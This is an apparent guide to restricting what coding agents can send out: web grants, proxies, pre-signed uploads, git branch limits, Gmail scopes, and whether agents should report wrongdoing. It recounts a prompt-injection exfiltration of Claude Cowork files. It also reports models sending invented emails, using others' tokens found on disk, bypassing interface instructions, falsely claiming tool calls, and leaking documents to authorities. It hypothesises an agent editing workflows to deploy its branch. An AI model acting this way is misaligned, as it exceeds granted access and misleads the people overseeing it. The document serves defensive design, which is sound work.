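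An agent can also leak data this way by mistake. If a test fails with an error that quotes a customer's record, the agent might paste the whole message into a search engine, as engineers often do. Codex reduces this risk by answering web searches from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The query goes only to OpenAI, which in the usual setup already receives the prompt.

### Rules about methods and paths

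A rule that permits only GET and HEAD would probably have stopped the false murder tip even with the police form's domain allowed, because most web forms submit with POST. It would also block publishing to the npm registry, which uses PUT.

A request's method often doesn't show whether the request reads or writes data. Git over HTTPS uses POST both to fetch code and to push it, so a GET-only rule prevents an agent from cloning a repository. The POST path ends in `git-upload-pack` for a fetch and `git-receive-pack` for a push, so a path rule can allow one without the other. But a path rule can't separate reads from writes in GitHub's GraphQL API, which takes both as POST requests to a single path and distinguishes them only by the request body.

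HTTPS also encrypts the method and the path. The Codex proxy has a read-only mode, called "limited", that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the proxy can't determine the method of an HTTPS request unless it decrypts the connection. Without decryption, limited mode blocks all HTTPS connections.

### Decrypting the traffic

To decrypt a connection to registry.npmjs.org, a proxy has to impersonate the site. It creates a certificate for that domain and signs it with a certificate authority that the sandbox is configured to trust. The command encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts and checks it, then encrypts it again for the real registry. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex rules can then match a request's method, path, query parameters and headers, and remove or change headers before forwarding it. Those rules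 could distinguish a git fetch from a push, but not a GraphQL read from a write.

The proxy then handles every password and customer record in plain text, and anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any site to the programs that trust it. Programs that carry their own list of trusted authorities reject the proxy's certificates and fail. Vaughan recommends decryption for auditing in large companies but not for casual development.

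Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but only to insert credentials. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy acts as a broker, substituting the token as the request leaves. The user can name the hosts that may receive the token. If the user names none, the proxy replaces the placeholder in requests to any allowed host. Because the proxy makes this replacement inside the request's contents, an agent that pasted the placeholder into a public comment on such a host might publish the real token.

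A company that wants to filter Claude Code's traffic by content has to supply its own proxy. Claude Code's domain rules don't apply to traffic through that proxy, so the proxy has to enforce a domain list as well. Claude Code runs separate proxies for HTTP and SOCKS, an older protocol that some tools use, and a command can connect to either. If the company replaces only one, uninspected traffic can still reach every domain Claude Code allows through the other.

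### Rules about where an address came from

Another approach is to let an agent fetch only addresses it did not compose. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes such a rule for a tool that developers can add to their own agents, separate from the WebFetch tool in Claude Code. The tool fetches an address only if that address has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. An injected instruction to add private data to an attacker's address therefore fails, because the combined address has not appeared in the conversation. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, and developers can cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. Anthropic says some risk remains and advises against using the tool where an agent handles both untrusted input and sensitive data.

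The protection depends on which sources of addresses count. The documented rules allow addresses from the results of tools that run on the developer's side. A coding agent's shell is often such a tool, and an agent that can run `echo` can make any address appear in a result. A newer version of the documentation adds a setting, `url_sources`, that lets developers exclude addresses that appear only in those results. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic also stopped the fetch tool from following links found in pages it had fetched, after a researcher used such links to extract personal details.

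ChatGPT and related OpenAI agents may automatically load a web address only if it exactly matches one in an index of addresses already known to be public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds the index, so an address that someone has just assembled from a user's data will almost never match. When an address doesn't match, OpenAI tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. In some cases it shows the user exactly what the request would transmit.

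OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites partly because trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and a check on the first address misses the second. A proxy like Claude Code's is less exposed to this problem because a redirect to another host requires a new connection, which the proxy also checks. OpenAI's other reason is that strict lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Its own rule still produces some warnings, because some websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

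Both rules suit a tool that fetches pages for a model to read. They would be hard to apply to shell commands, because ordinary programs build addresses all the time. For example, npm looks up a package at an address it builds from the package's name, which nobody has typed into the conversation.

### Reach by destination, data type and purpose

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, August 2026) proposes making each web grant much more specific. By default, an agent could not reach any destination. For each task, it would receive a narrow, revocable set of capabilities. Each capability would state the destination, the type of data the agent may send there and the purpose of the transfer. A trusted authority would issue the capabilities, so an agent could not gain access just by claiming a good purpose.

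The idea comes from earlier work on unwanted network traffic. In one design, a sender first had to get permission from the receiver, and devices along the route discarded traffic that lacked it. Tran and colleagues add data type and purpose because a rule about destinations alone can't stop an agent from "oversharing with an approved one". In the build example, the log storage service may receive a test log but not a customer's address.

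A program called a sidecar would run next to each agent to enforce this. It would intercept every request, tool call and message, then allow it, redact it, refuse it or refer it to a person. Fixed rules would decide the clear cases. A separate engine would decide the rest from context, such as the user's intent, the current task and the sensitivity of the data.

Tran and colleagues present a reference architecture and report no tests of it. They argue against existing defences on the grounds that language models are unpredictable and open to manipulation, but their own engine for judging context may use one. Moving that model out of the agent helps, because text that misleads the agent does not automatically mislead the engine. They concede that an attacker could still manipulate the context the agent gives the engine. They also leave open how finely a capability should distinguish types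 of data, which is hard to settle even for the test log in the build example.

The sidecar would also need to read what the agent sends. For a tool call this is simple, because the sidecar can intercept the call before anything encrypts it. If a shell command opens its own HTTPS connection, that connection would have to go through a decrypting proxy, with all the drawbacks that brings.

### The web grant for the failing build

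The agent has four outbound jobs, but only the package download needs general web access. The push, the log upload and the email each need a narrower channel of their own, so their hosts don't belong in this grant. Written as a Codex permission profile, following the samples in OpenAI's *Permissions*, the web grant could be:

```toml
default_permissions = "build-repair"

[permissions.build-repair]
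extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.build-repair.network]
enabled = true
mode = "limited"

[permissions.build-repair.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

Permission profiles are still in beta. The `mode` line follows Vaughan's examples and does not appear in OpenAI's table of settings, so a company should test that it works. The company also has to turn on decryption, or limited mode will block the registry's HTTPS connections. The profile doesn't need a final rule denying all other domains, because Codex already refuses hosts that no rule allows.

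In Tran and colleagues' terms, the destination is one host, the data type is the names and versions of packages, and the purpose is to install them. The profile enforces the destination and a rough version of the purpose, since the agent can download packages but not publish them. It does not check the data type.

The agent therefore can't open an issue on GitHub, fill in a form or send mail through a web service from a sandboxed command. The profile doesn't cover connectors and MCP servers, which have their own controls, so the developer should also disconnect any that the task doesn't need. If someone approves a request from Codex to run a command outside the sandbox, the profile doesn't apply to that command either.

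Several things remain possible under this grant:

- Every program in the sandbox can use it, not just npm. Inside the sandbox the grant is ambient authority, available to any script in any package that the agent installs.
- A program can put customer data in an address and request it from the registry. The data would reach the registry's operator, who is not supposed to have it, although an outside attacker would not normally be able to read the operator's logs.
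- The agent can download a harmful package, by misjudgement or because someone misled it. The package's code runs in the sandbox, and if the agent adds the package to its fix, the code will also run on the build server and on colleagues' machines.

The company could reduce the second risk with rules that allow only the paths of packages the project already uses. But the build may be broken because it needs a package the project doesn't use yet.

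The grant may also be too narrow. After an install, npm checks for known vulnerabilities by sending the registry a list of the installed packages in a POST request. Limited mode blocks this request, but the install still succeeds. Some packages download extra files from github.com while installing, and those installs will fail. Allowing github.com would fix them, but it would also let the agent read from a site where anyone can have an account and send data to it in the addresses it requests. A safer fix is for the company to copy the files to an internal mirror and allow that host instead.

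## File uploads and code pushes

The agent repairing the build also has to upload the test log and push a branch. Both jobs send data out by design, so a rule that permits only reading can't control them, and a domain rule leaves most of the important questions open. Besides the domain, an upload grant has to fix:

- Whose account receives the file. Customers of a storage service often share one domain, so the log could end up in a stranger's account.
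- Which files may go. The agent needs to send the test log but not the customer records stored near it.
- How large a file may be.
- How many uploads the agent may make. Without this limit, the agent could get around a size limit by splitting a file.
- Who can read the file afterwards. The same host may serve both private files and public ones.

### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access only the folder the user selects. An allowlist restricts the virtual machine's network access, but the list has to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without it. That service also accepts file uploads from any customer, and the key sent with an upload determines whose account receives the file.

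In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how an outsider could use it to steal a user's files. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a document from elsewhere that contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a file of financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without needing anyone's approval. The demonstration used a Claude Haiku model, but PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, to leak customer records the same way.

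Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, had already described the flaw in Anthropic's chat product. He wrote that either an outside attacker or the model itself might exploit it. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, the method could send out many files of up to 30 MB each. Anthropic first classified the report as a "model safety issue" and told users to stop Claude if it used data unexpectedly. It later accepted that such reports fall within its security programme. Better training could have made the leak less likely, but the upload was possible only because the network rules allowed it.

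The key in the document gave the agent write access to the attacker's account, which nobody on the user's side had granted. Because such keys are plain text, an agent can gain new authority from anything it reads.

### Anthropic's repair

Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to the virtual machine. It rejects any other key, including one found in a document. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves.

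The check had to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers could not detect the problem. The attacker's key was valid, and he was entitled to upload files to his own account. The upload was illegitimate only because it came from someone else's Cowork session. Anthropic explains that "only the VM knows provenance", since its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program.

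However, because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, a program that took full control of the machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

The token rule also helps when there is no attacker. If an agent's own token fails and it tries a colleague's API key that it found in the folder, much as the agent at PocketOS found a hosting token, the proxy rejects that key. However, checking the token doesn't stop the agent from uploading the wrong file to the right account.

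Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function reachable through the domain. By the strict definition, such an entry is a poor capability because it authorises use of a whole site without designating an account or function. Before adding a domain, a developer should therefore ask what a stranger with an account there could receive. Allowing a general cloud storage domain for the test log could recreate the Cowork leak, since an attacker could supply access to his own storage.

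### Pre-signed links

Cloud storage services offer a much narrower kind of grant. Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores files in containers called buckets. Anyone with suitable AWS credentials can create a pre-signed link, a web address that lets its holder perform one operation on one file without having credentials. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, the creator specifies:

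- the bucket
- the file's name in the bucket
- the HTTP method, such as GET to download or PUT to upload
- the expiry time

A pre-signed link includes a signature computed from details including the file name and deadline, so changing either makes the link invalid. It also can't authorise anything that its creator's credentials don't allow. The link is an everyday example of a capability, because a single string designates a file and authorises an operation on it.

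The link's main weakness is that, like a macaroon, it works for anyone who has it. According to AWS, a link can last up to seven days, though it stops working sooner if the credentials behind it expire. Until then, a holder can use it repeatedly, and each upload replaces any existing file of that name. If the agent leaked its upload link, a stranger could replace the test log but not read it, while a leaked download link would let the stranger read the file. Willison (2026) describes a case involving Microsoft's OneDrive in which a prompt injection could leak ready-made download links, letting an attacker fetch the files.

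AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) warns that presigned URLs can also leak through logs, because programs and proxies routinely record the URLs they handle. It recommends removing the signature before logging a URL. A company can also restrict its bucket to requests from its own network, or reject signatures more than a few minutes old.

To cancel a single link, the company has to disable the credentials that signed it or remove their permissions, which also breaks other links that depend on them. Signing each task's links with separate temporary credentials would limit the breakage to that task's links.

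An ordinary pre-signed link does not have to limit the file's size. AWS's *POST Policy* describes a signed document that can restrict the file's size, its name, its content type and who may read it. The content type is only a label that the uploader supplies, so requiring "text/plain" doesn't stop someone from uploading a customer database under that label. The documentation's sample policy sets access to "public-read". If the bucket still accepts this setting, a developer who copied the sample and changed only the names could make every test log public.

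### The upload grant for the failing build

If the log storage service uses AWS's format, the launcher could sign this policy:

```json
{
  "expiration": "2026-12-07T18:00:00.000Z",
  "conditions": [
    {"bucket": "company-test-logs"},
    {"key": "logs/build-417"},
    {"Content-Type": "text/plain"},
    ["content-length-range", 1, 5242880]
  ]
}
```

A working policy also needs a few lines describing the signature. This one specifies the bucket, which fixes the receiving account, and it allows only one file name and at most 5 MiB. The form can't include fields that aren't in the policy, so the agent can't add a setting that makes the log public. The bucket's rules determine who can read the log.

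The policy doesn't limit the number of uploads or control which local file the agent sends. A broker outside the sandbox can do both. The launcher gives the signed form to the broker, which offers the agent an `upload_test_log` tool that takes no arguments. The broker reads the log from a fixed path, uploads it once and discards the form. The agent never sees the form, and the storage domain stays off the sandbox's allowlist. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists a comparable tool for agents in its automation service. That tool uploads at most ten files, and only to the agent's own repository.

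A mistaken upload could still expose a lot of data, because the agent can write to the log file before the broker reads it, and a failing test can print customer data there. At 500 bytes per record, 5 MiB holds about 10,000 customer records. The storage company and everyone with access to that bucket could read them. If the log contained the access token from the repository, any of these people could act on all the company's repositories until someone replaced the token. If ordinary logs take up 200 KB, a 1 MB limit would reduce the worst case to about 2,000 records without interfering with normal work.

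Giving the agent the company's storage key instead would be much worse. The agent could upload any number of files and, depending on the key's permissions, might also be able to read or delete older logs.

Choosing files by name is less reliable when an agent uploads a whole project. Claude Code can send a local repository to a cloud session as a bundle of up to 100 MB. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials, such as `.env`. But Anthropic notes that the session still receives any committed version of such a file. In the build example, the upload would include a committed token and any customer records in an ordinary test file.

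### Git proxies and branch limits

A code push needs similar limits on its destination, contents and frequency. The company-wide access token in the build example is far too broad.

Claude Code's web version keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine where the agent works. A push takes this route:

1. The git program in the virtual machine contacts Anthropic's git proxy, using a credential created for that purpose.
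2. The proxy verifies the credential and inspects the push, refusing it if it targets any branch other than the session's own.
3. The proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push to GitHub.

The proxy is a git-aware broker. It also limits GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. These controls are separate from the session's network setting, so setting it to "None" doesn't stop pushes. The documentation defines the permitted branch as the "current working branch", and a company should test whether the permitted branch changes when the agent switches branches.

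GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has similar limits. It can reach only the repository it is working on and push to only one branch, either an existing pull request's branch or a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. GitHub's *Application card* adds that each commit message links to the session's log, so a reviewer can look up why the agent made a change.

A company that runs its own agent can get a narrow token by registering a GitHub App, which is an identity for software rather than a person. The launcher requests a token for specific repositories and permissions, and the token expires after an hour. As with Railway's tokens, getting a narrow one takes deliberate effort. If the launcher doesn't name any repositories, the token covers every one the app can reach, and if it doesn't name any permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions.

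These tokens also can't be limited to a branch, because permission to write to a repository's contents covers all its branches. The company therefore still needs a proxy or a branch protection rule at the code host. Some products combine several limits automatically. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token its coding agent uses for repository work is limited by the user's permissions or the app's, whichever are narrower.

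### Jobs that run after a push

When an agent pushes code to a branch, that code can end up running outside the agent's sandbox. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs defined by workflow files in the repository. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that these jobs can start whenever someone pushes or merges a change. A test job typically downloads the new code and runs it with whatever access the job has.

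Each job receives a temporary token for the repository. *Granite* (2025), which proposes finer control over these tokens, explains that they cover 16 types of content and that all steps in a job share the same permissions. If a workflow declares no permissions, the repository's default applies, which can allow writing to everything. A job may also receive secrets, such as the key for publishing a release. GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it.

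An agent could misuse this authority without looking for a credential. Suppose the agent repairing the build can't reproduce the failure in its sandbox. It notices that the deployment job runs only on the main branch, so it edits the workflow file to run the job on its own branch too. The agent needs only its permission to push to that one branch to do this. Running the job would test the fix under realistic conditions, but it would also release unfinished code to customers.

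A code push can also expose secrets to the agent. The agent might add a line to a test that prints the job's settings, which might include a secret. GitHub tries to hide secrets in job logs but can't guarantee it, because a program may change their form before printing them. When the agent reads the log to find out why the build failed, any secret still visible enters its prompt.

By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Workflows don't run on its changes until a person with write access approves them, and GitHub advises reviewers to check edits to workflow files especially carefully. Administrators have been able to turn off this approval requirement since March 2026 (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or read its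 secrets.

The option exists because waiting for approval delays test results. An agent fixing a broken build relies mostly on those results. A reasonable compromise is to run tests automatically without secrets and require approval only for jobs that release or deploy. GitHub supports this by letting a company attach secrets to a protected environment, which withholds them until the job gets the required approval.

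In some repositories, a comment can also start a job that deploys infrastructure. Claude Code's "auto-fix" feature responds to failed tests and review comments, and it may post replies from the user's GitHub account. Anthropic suggests considering turning the feature off in repositories where comments can start such jobs.

### The push grant for the failing build

The launcher first requests a one-hour token for a single repository:

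```json
{
  "repositories": ["app"],
  "permissions": {"contents": "write"}
}
```

It gives this token to a git proxy, which applies the remaining limits:

```text
branch:         fix/build-417 only
history:        no deletion or forced overwriting
pushes:         at most 10
changed files:  at most 20 per push
refuse:         changes to .github/workflows/
```

GitHub already offers several of these limits for agents that run in its automation service. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a push tool that can turn a change to a protected file into an issue for a person to review. The tool allows one push per run by default, but the build repair needs a higher limit because the first fix may fail. A new pull request may change at most 100 files by default, and developers can adjust this number.

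An existing workflow may run a test or script that the agent can edit, so refusing changes to workflow files isn't enough. The company should also give the test job a read-only token and no secrets, and require approval for the release job. If the fault is in a workflow file, the agent will have to describe the fix and leave a person to make it.

A mistaken push under this grant exposes less than a mistaken upload. The customer records and the access token are already in the private repository, so copying them to another branch doesn't show them to anyone new. With the developer's own token, the agent could push the same files to a public repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) points out that public issues, pull requests and comments can also leak secrets, and a token with only the permission above can't open an issue.

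The greater danger is that the fix on the branch could copy a test file containing customer records into the product's installation package without the reviewer noticing. The release job would then send those records to everyone who installs the product.

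## Email and other messages to people

The last outbound job in the build example is the email to the release manager. A message to a person is harder to limit than a download, an upload or a push, because most of the harm it can do comes from its meaning. "The build works" and "the build is broken" go to the same address and are about the same length, so a proxy that checks address and size can't determine which is true.

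A sender can't take an email back once another organisation's mail server has accepted it. Some chat services let people delete a message, though a colleague may already have read it in a notification. The usual remedy is to send a correction, which helps if the first message was wrong but not if it disclosed a customer's record.

Messages also carry the account owner's name, so if the agent writes from the developer's mailbox, the recipient will assume that the developer wrote the message and may treat it as a promise or an accusation. Giving the agent its own address, such as build-agent@company.example, avoids this and keeps the agent out of the developer's mail, but people may ignore messages from a machine.

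### Emails that Claude Opus 4.6 sent without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. The finding appears in the model's system card, a report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model.

In one test of computer use, where the model works through a graphical interface, researchers altered the environment to make each task impossible. When asked to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes invented the email and sent it. The email presumably went to the person the user had named, so a limit on recipients would not have helped. A forwarding tool that accepts only the identifier of an existing message would have prevented this, because the agent would have had nothing to forward.

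Impossible tasks are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work, although missing emails are common. More worryingly, Opus 4.6 took such shortcuts even when its standing instructions discouraged them, which earlier models had not done. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic believes that prompting can correct the model's excessive drive to finish tasks. The system card only partly supports this, since prompting reduced the behaviour in coding but not in computer use.

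Anthropic's staff saw related problems while using the model for their own work. In one case, Claude needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found an access token for Slack, the company's chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used `curl`, a general program for web requests, to question a Slack bot in a public channel from the user's account. The question may have been harmless, but colleagues could see it under the user's name. Removing an email or chat tool would not have prevented this, because the agent could post with the token and a network connection. In another case, the model made a pull request with a GitHub token that it knew belonged to a different employee.

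### The alleged email to the FBI

In September 2026, a user alleged that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covered the claim on 20 September. A post on X with screenshots of the exchange drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that ChatGPT had sent the email.

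Even genuine screenshots would not settle the matter, because a model can describe actions it never took. For example, when Anthropic reviewed the training of Opus 4.6, it found cases where the model claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. The account's sent folder would be better evidence. The user's earlier requests would also matter, since the model may have taken a vague one as permission.

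In the screenshots, ChatGPT reportedly promised "no more" unauthorised actions. Such a promise would not reduce ChatGPT's authority, because an app keeps its access to a Gmail account until someone revokes it.

### Tests in which models contacted the authorities

Anthropic's May 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison, are better evidence that models will write to the authorities. The researchers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it a command line, and included an instruction such as "take initiative". It frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions in situations that could look ethically questionable.

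A coding agent nearly always has a command line. Some agents also receive a milder version of the instruction. For example, Copilot CLI's autopilot mode automatically sends a message telling the agent to settle open questions by making decisions. Few sessions involve serious wrongdoing, but an agent could act on a mistaken belief that it has found some. It could, for instance, mistake invented accounts written to test fraud-detection software for real fraud.

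By February 2026, this behaviour was extremely rare in Anthropic's tests, though Opus 4.6 was slightly more prone to it than Opus 4.5. The 2025 result is not directly comparable because it concerned prompts that invited bold action. Every case occurred in a simulated large organisation deliberately concealing serious harm, such as a contaminated public water supply. The model typically leaked confidential documents to regulators or the press. Anthropic ran about 2,400 simulated investigations per model and acknowledges that tests on this scale will miss some very rare failures. Models from other companies can behave similarly, as GPT-5.5 did when it warned the investors in the startup scenario.

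Anthropic recommends against deploying Opus 4.6 where it has powerful tools and may see information that a reasonable person could read as evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. This advice is hard to follow with a coding agent because people don't usually check a whole repository for such material before asking for a bug fix. It is easier to limit whom the agent can write to.

### Six ways to grant messaging

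The possible grants run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Grant | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Messages that no person has chosen to send | Someone has to read and send each draft, so nothing goes out overnight |
| Reply only | Contact with people who have not written first | The agent can't start a conversation, even to report an urgent fault |
| Fixed recipients | Messages to anyone not on the list | Someone has to choose the recipients before the task starts |
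| Fixed template | Wording or pasted data that the template has no place for | The agent can't explain a problem that the template's author did not foresee |
| Delayed sending with cancellation | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Every message arrives late, and someone has to watch the queue |
| Free sending | Nothing | No preparation, but the agent can write anything to anyone |

The order is only approximate, because the grants limit different things. A list of recipients restricts only who receives a message, and a template restricts only its content, so a company can set a tighter limit by combining them than by using either alone.

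Allowing an agent to draft messages but not send them is the safest permission if the person reads the drafts. Someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them. A short draft to a familiar colleague takes a few seconds to check, but one with a long log attached may take longer to check than to write by hand.

Restricting an agent to replies is weaker protection than it looks because any outsider can become an allowed recipient by writing first. An attacker could email the agent a question about a customer and receive the answer. An email can also direct replies to a different address, and a reply to a mailing list may reach hundreds of people. The tool that sends replies therefore has to set the address itself and leave out anyone copied on the original email.

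An agent that can email only fixed recipients can't email a customer about an impossible date of birth or write to the FBI. But a single address can forward to many people. If release-team@company.example is a mailing list that includes outside contractors, permission to write to that one address gives the agent the authority to inform everyone on the list. Someone should check who is on the list before granting that permission.

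Templates work best when each field accepts only a few values. A "result" field that accepts only "passed" or "failed" can't hold a customer record. People tend to ask for a comments field, but adding one brings back most of the problems of free text.

A delay before sending helps only if someone can check the message in that time. Ten minutes may be enough in mid-afternoon, but nobody will be watching at three in the morning, so an overnight message should wait until people are at work. The agent can also use the delay to correct itself. For example, it might report that the build works, then see a slower test fail and cancel the report before anyone reads it. This is useful alongside human review but a poor substitute for it, because the agent has to notice its own mistake.

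### Gmail's permission scopes

An app that wants access to a Gmail account asks the user to approve one or more scopes, which are named permissions. Google publishes the full list. These are the most relevant for an agent that writes messages:

- `gmail.send` allows an app to send email on the user's behalf.
- `gmail.compose` allows it to manage drafts and send email.
- `gmail.metadata` allows it to see labels and headers, but not the body of a message.
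- `gmail.insert` allows it to add messages to the user's own mailbox.

No Gmail scope lets an app write drafts without also letting it send, and none limits the recipients, the wording or the number of messages. One scope for add-ons allows drafting and sending only while the user is interacting with the add-on, so a coding agent that works unattended can't use it.

Google makes permission to draft email harder to get than permission to send it. It classifies `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.compose` as "restricted", so an app that requests `gmail.compose` has to pass a stricter review. A developer who wants an agent only to prepare drafts must request a broader permission than one whose agent sends mail directly.

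A broker can supply the missing limit. For draft only, the broker holds a token with the `gmail.compose` scope but offers the agent just one function, which creates a draft. Google would let the broker send the draft, but the broker has no code for doing so in response to the agent. For reply only, the broker needs `gmail.send` and `gmail.metadata`:

```
def make_replier(gmail, permitted):
    def reply(message_id, body):
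        if message_id not in permitted: refuse
        sender = gmail.read_headers(message_id).sender
        gmail.send(to = sender, body = body)
    return reply
```

The developer chooses which messages are in `permitted`, and the agent receives only `reply`. The agent names a message and supplies the text, and the broker looks up the address.

These limits depend on the broker working correctly, because its token can still send anything to anyone. A broker with only the `gmail.insert` scope could instead place the proposed text in the user's own inbox, for the user to copy into a new message. Someone who took over that broker could not send mail with its token, but they could probably add a convincing fake message from the user's bank to the inbox.

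Ready-made integrations may request more permissions than a task needs. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the automation tool n8n says his project only needs permission to send Gmail messages. Google detected requests for scopes that allow reading, modifying and drafting mail, as well as full access to the account. He suspects that n8n adds these scopes automatically. This is one person's account of one tool, but checking the scopes on the consent screen takes little time.

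### Web forms

The same six grants apply to web forms. Under draft only, the agent can fill in a form, but a person submits it. Some pages send what a user types to be saved or checked before the user presses the button, so it is safer for the agent to write its answers in a local file for the person to copy.

The limit on submitting forms has to apply to the request that leaves the machine. An instruction to stop before submitting is not enough, since a Claude model has already submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped. Hiding the submit button may not work either, because Opus 4.6 frequently got around broken web pages by running its own JavaScript or calling an exposed API, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface.

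A reply-only broker could let the agent comment only on issues where a colleague has asked for its help. A broker that fixes the recipient of an email could similarly restrict the agent to one form at one address, which would have excluded the police tip form in Philadelphia. A template could let the agent choose a category and a severity but write no free text. Delayed sending is harder with forms than with email, because many sites put a temporary code in the page and reject a form submitted after the code expires. The broker would then have to reload the page and fill in the form again.

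Public forms need the tightest limits. A mistaken comment on a private issue tracker may embarrass the developer, but a mistaken report to a public authority can divert an investigation or bring suspicion on an innocent person.

### Whether an agent should be able to report wrongdoing

Fixing the list of recipients would prevent the agent from contacting police, regulators or journalists on its own initiative. People disagree about whether that is desirable, because the agent may sometimes be right.

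The case for allowing reports is that people could die if an agent stays silent. Suppose an agent repairing a water company's software finds records showing that managers know the supply is poisonous and are hiding it. A human engineer who found the same records might well have a duty to tell someone, and many people would think badly of an engineer who just fixed the bug and said nothing. Complaining to the managers could lead them to destroy the evidence.

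Supporters can also point to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter in June 2025. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, the company's systems had flagged troubling descriptions of violence, but it did not alert the police at the time. Canadian leaders later called for new rules on how AI companies handle possible threats, and OpenAI wrote to a government minister to offer immediate changes. The case is a good argument for companies to have a procedure for passing on warnings, but a weaker one for letting the software contact the police, because OpenAI already had the information and could have reported it.

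One argument against letting an agent report suspected crimes is that it knows little. It may have seen only a few files from one repository, without the conversations that explain them, and it can't visit the site or question a witness. It may be wrong about whether the files are real. Even a fairly accurate agent would also make mostly false reports if real cases were rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains evidence of a serious crime, and the agent reports 90% of those sessions and one in 10,000 innocent ones. Over a million sessions, it would make 9 correct reports and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% would be correct. These rates are invented, but if real cases are rare, false alarms must be extremely rare for most reports to be correct.

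Someone could also trigger a report on purpose. Critics in Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* worry that a person could impersonate someone else, type violent threats into ChatGPT and get armed police sent to the victim's home. With a coding agent, an attacker could carry out a prompt injection that contains no instructions, by planting false evidence of wrongdoing in a company's repository so that the agent reports the company.

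People may also stop trusting an agent that can report them. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, argues that chatbot users who fear surveillance may hide the thoughts they need help with. It compares this problem to the Tarasoff case, in which a California court held that a therapist's duty to protect a threatened person can outweigh a patient's confidentiality. It also objects that American law lets a company disclose such conversations in an emergency but leaves the standards largely to the company.

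The Florida case shows how a report can pass through people before it reaches the police. The man had repeatedly described to ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, its human reviewers examined them, and the company then contacted the FBI. Before arresting him, detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent to the woman. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The reviewers could hardly have determined from the chats whether he owned guns, which is a reason to leave the investigation to the police.

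OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) credits the report of the plan with preventing physical harm. Nobody can be sure that the person arrested would have carried out the plan, but the threats were specific enough to justify acting on them.

A company can give its coding agents a similar internal channel. The agent gets a tool that sends messages to one fixed recipient, such as the compliance office, and has no way to contact anyone outside the company. A person there can ask for missing context and discard false alarms. If the concern is serious, that person can go to a regulator and take responsibility for doing so. In the invented example above, the 100 false reports would take some staff time but would not put 100 innocent people under investigation.

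The internal channel fails when whoever receives the report is part of the wrongdoing, which is quite possible in a case like the poisoned water supply. Sending reports to someone outside management, such as an audit committee or an outside law firm, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the company's managers decide whether to set up the channel and can usually shut it down.

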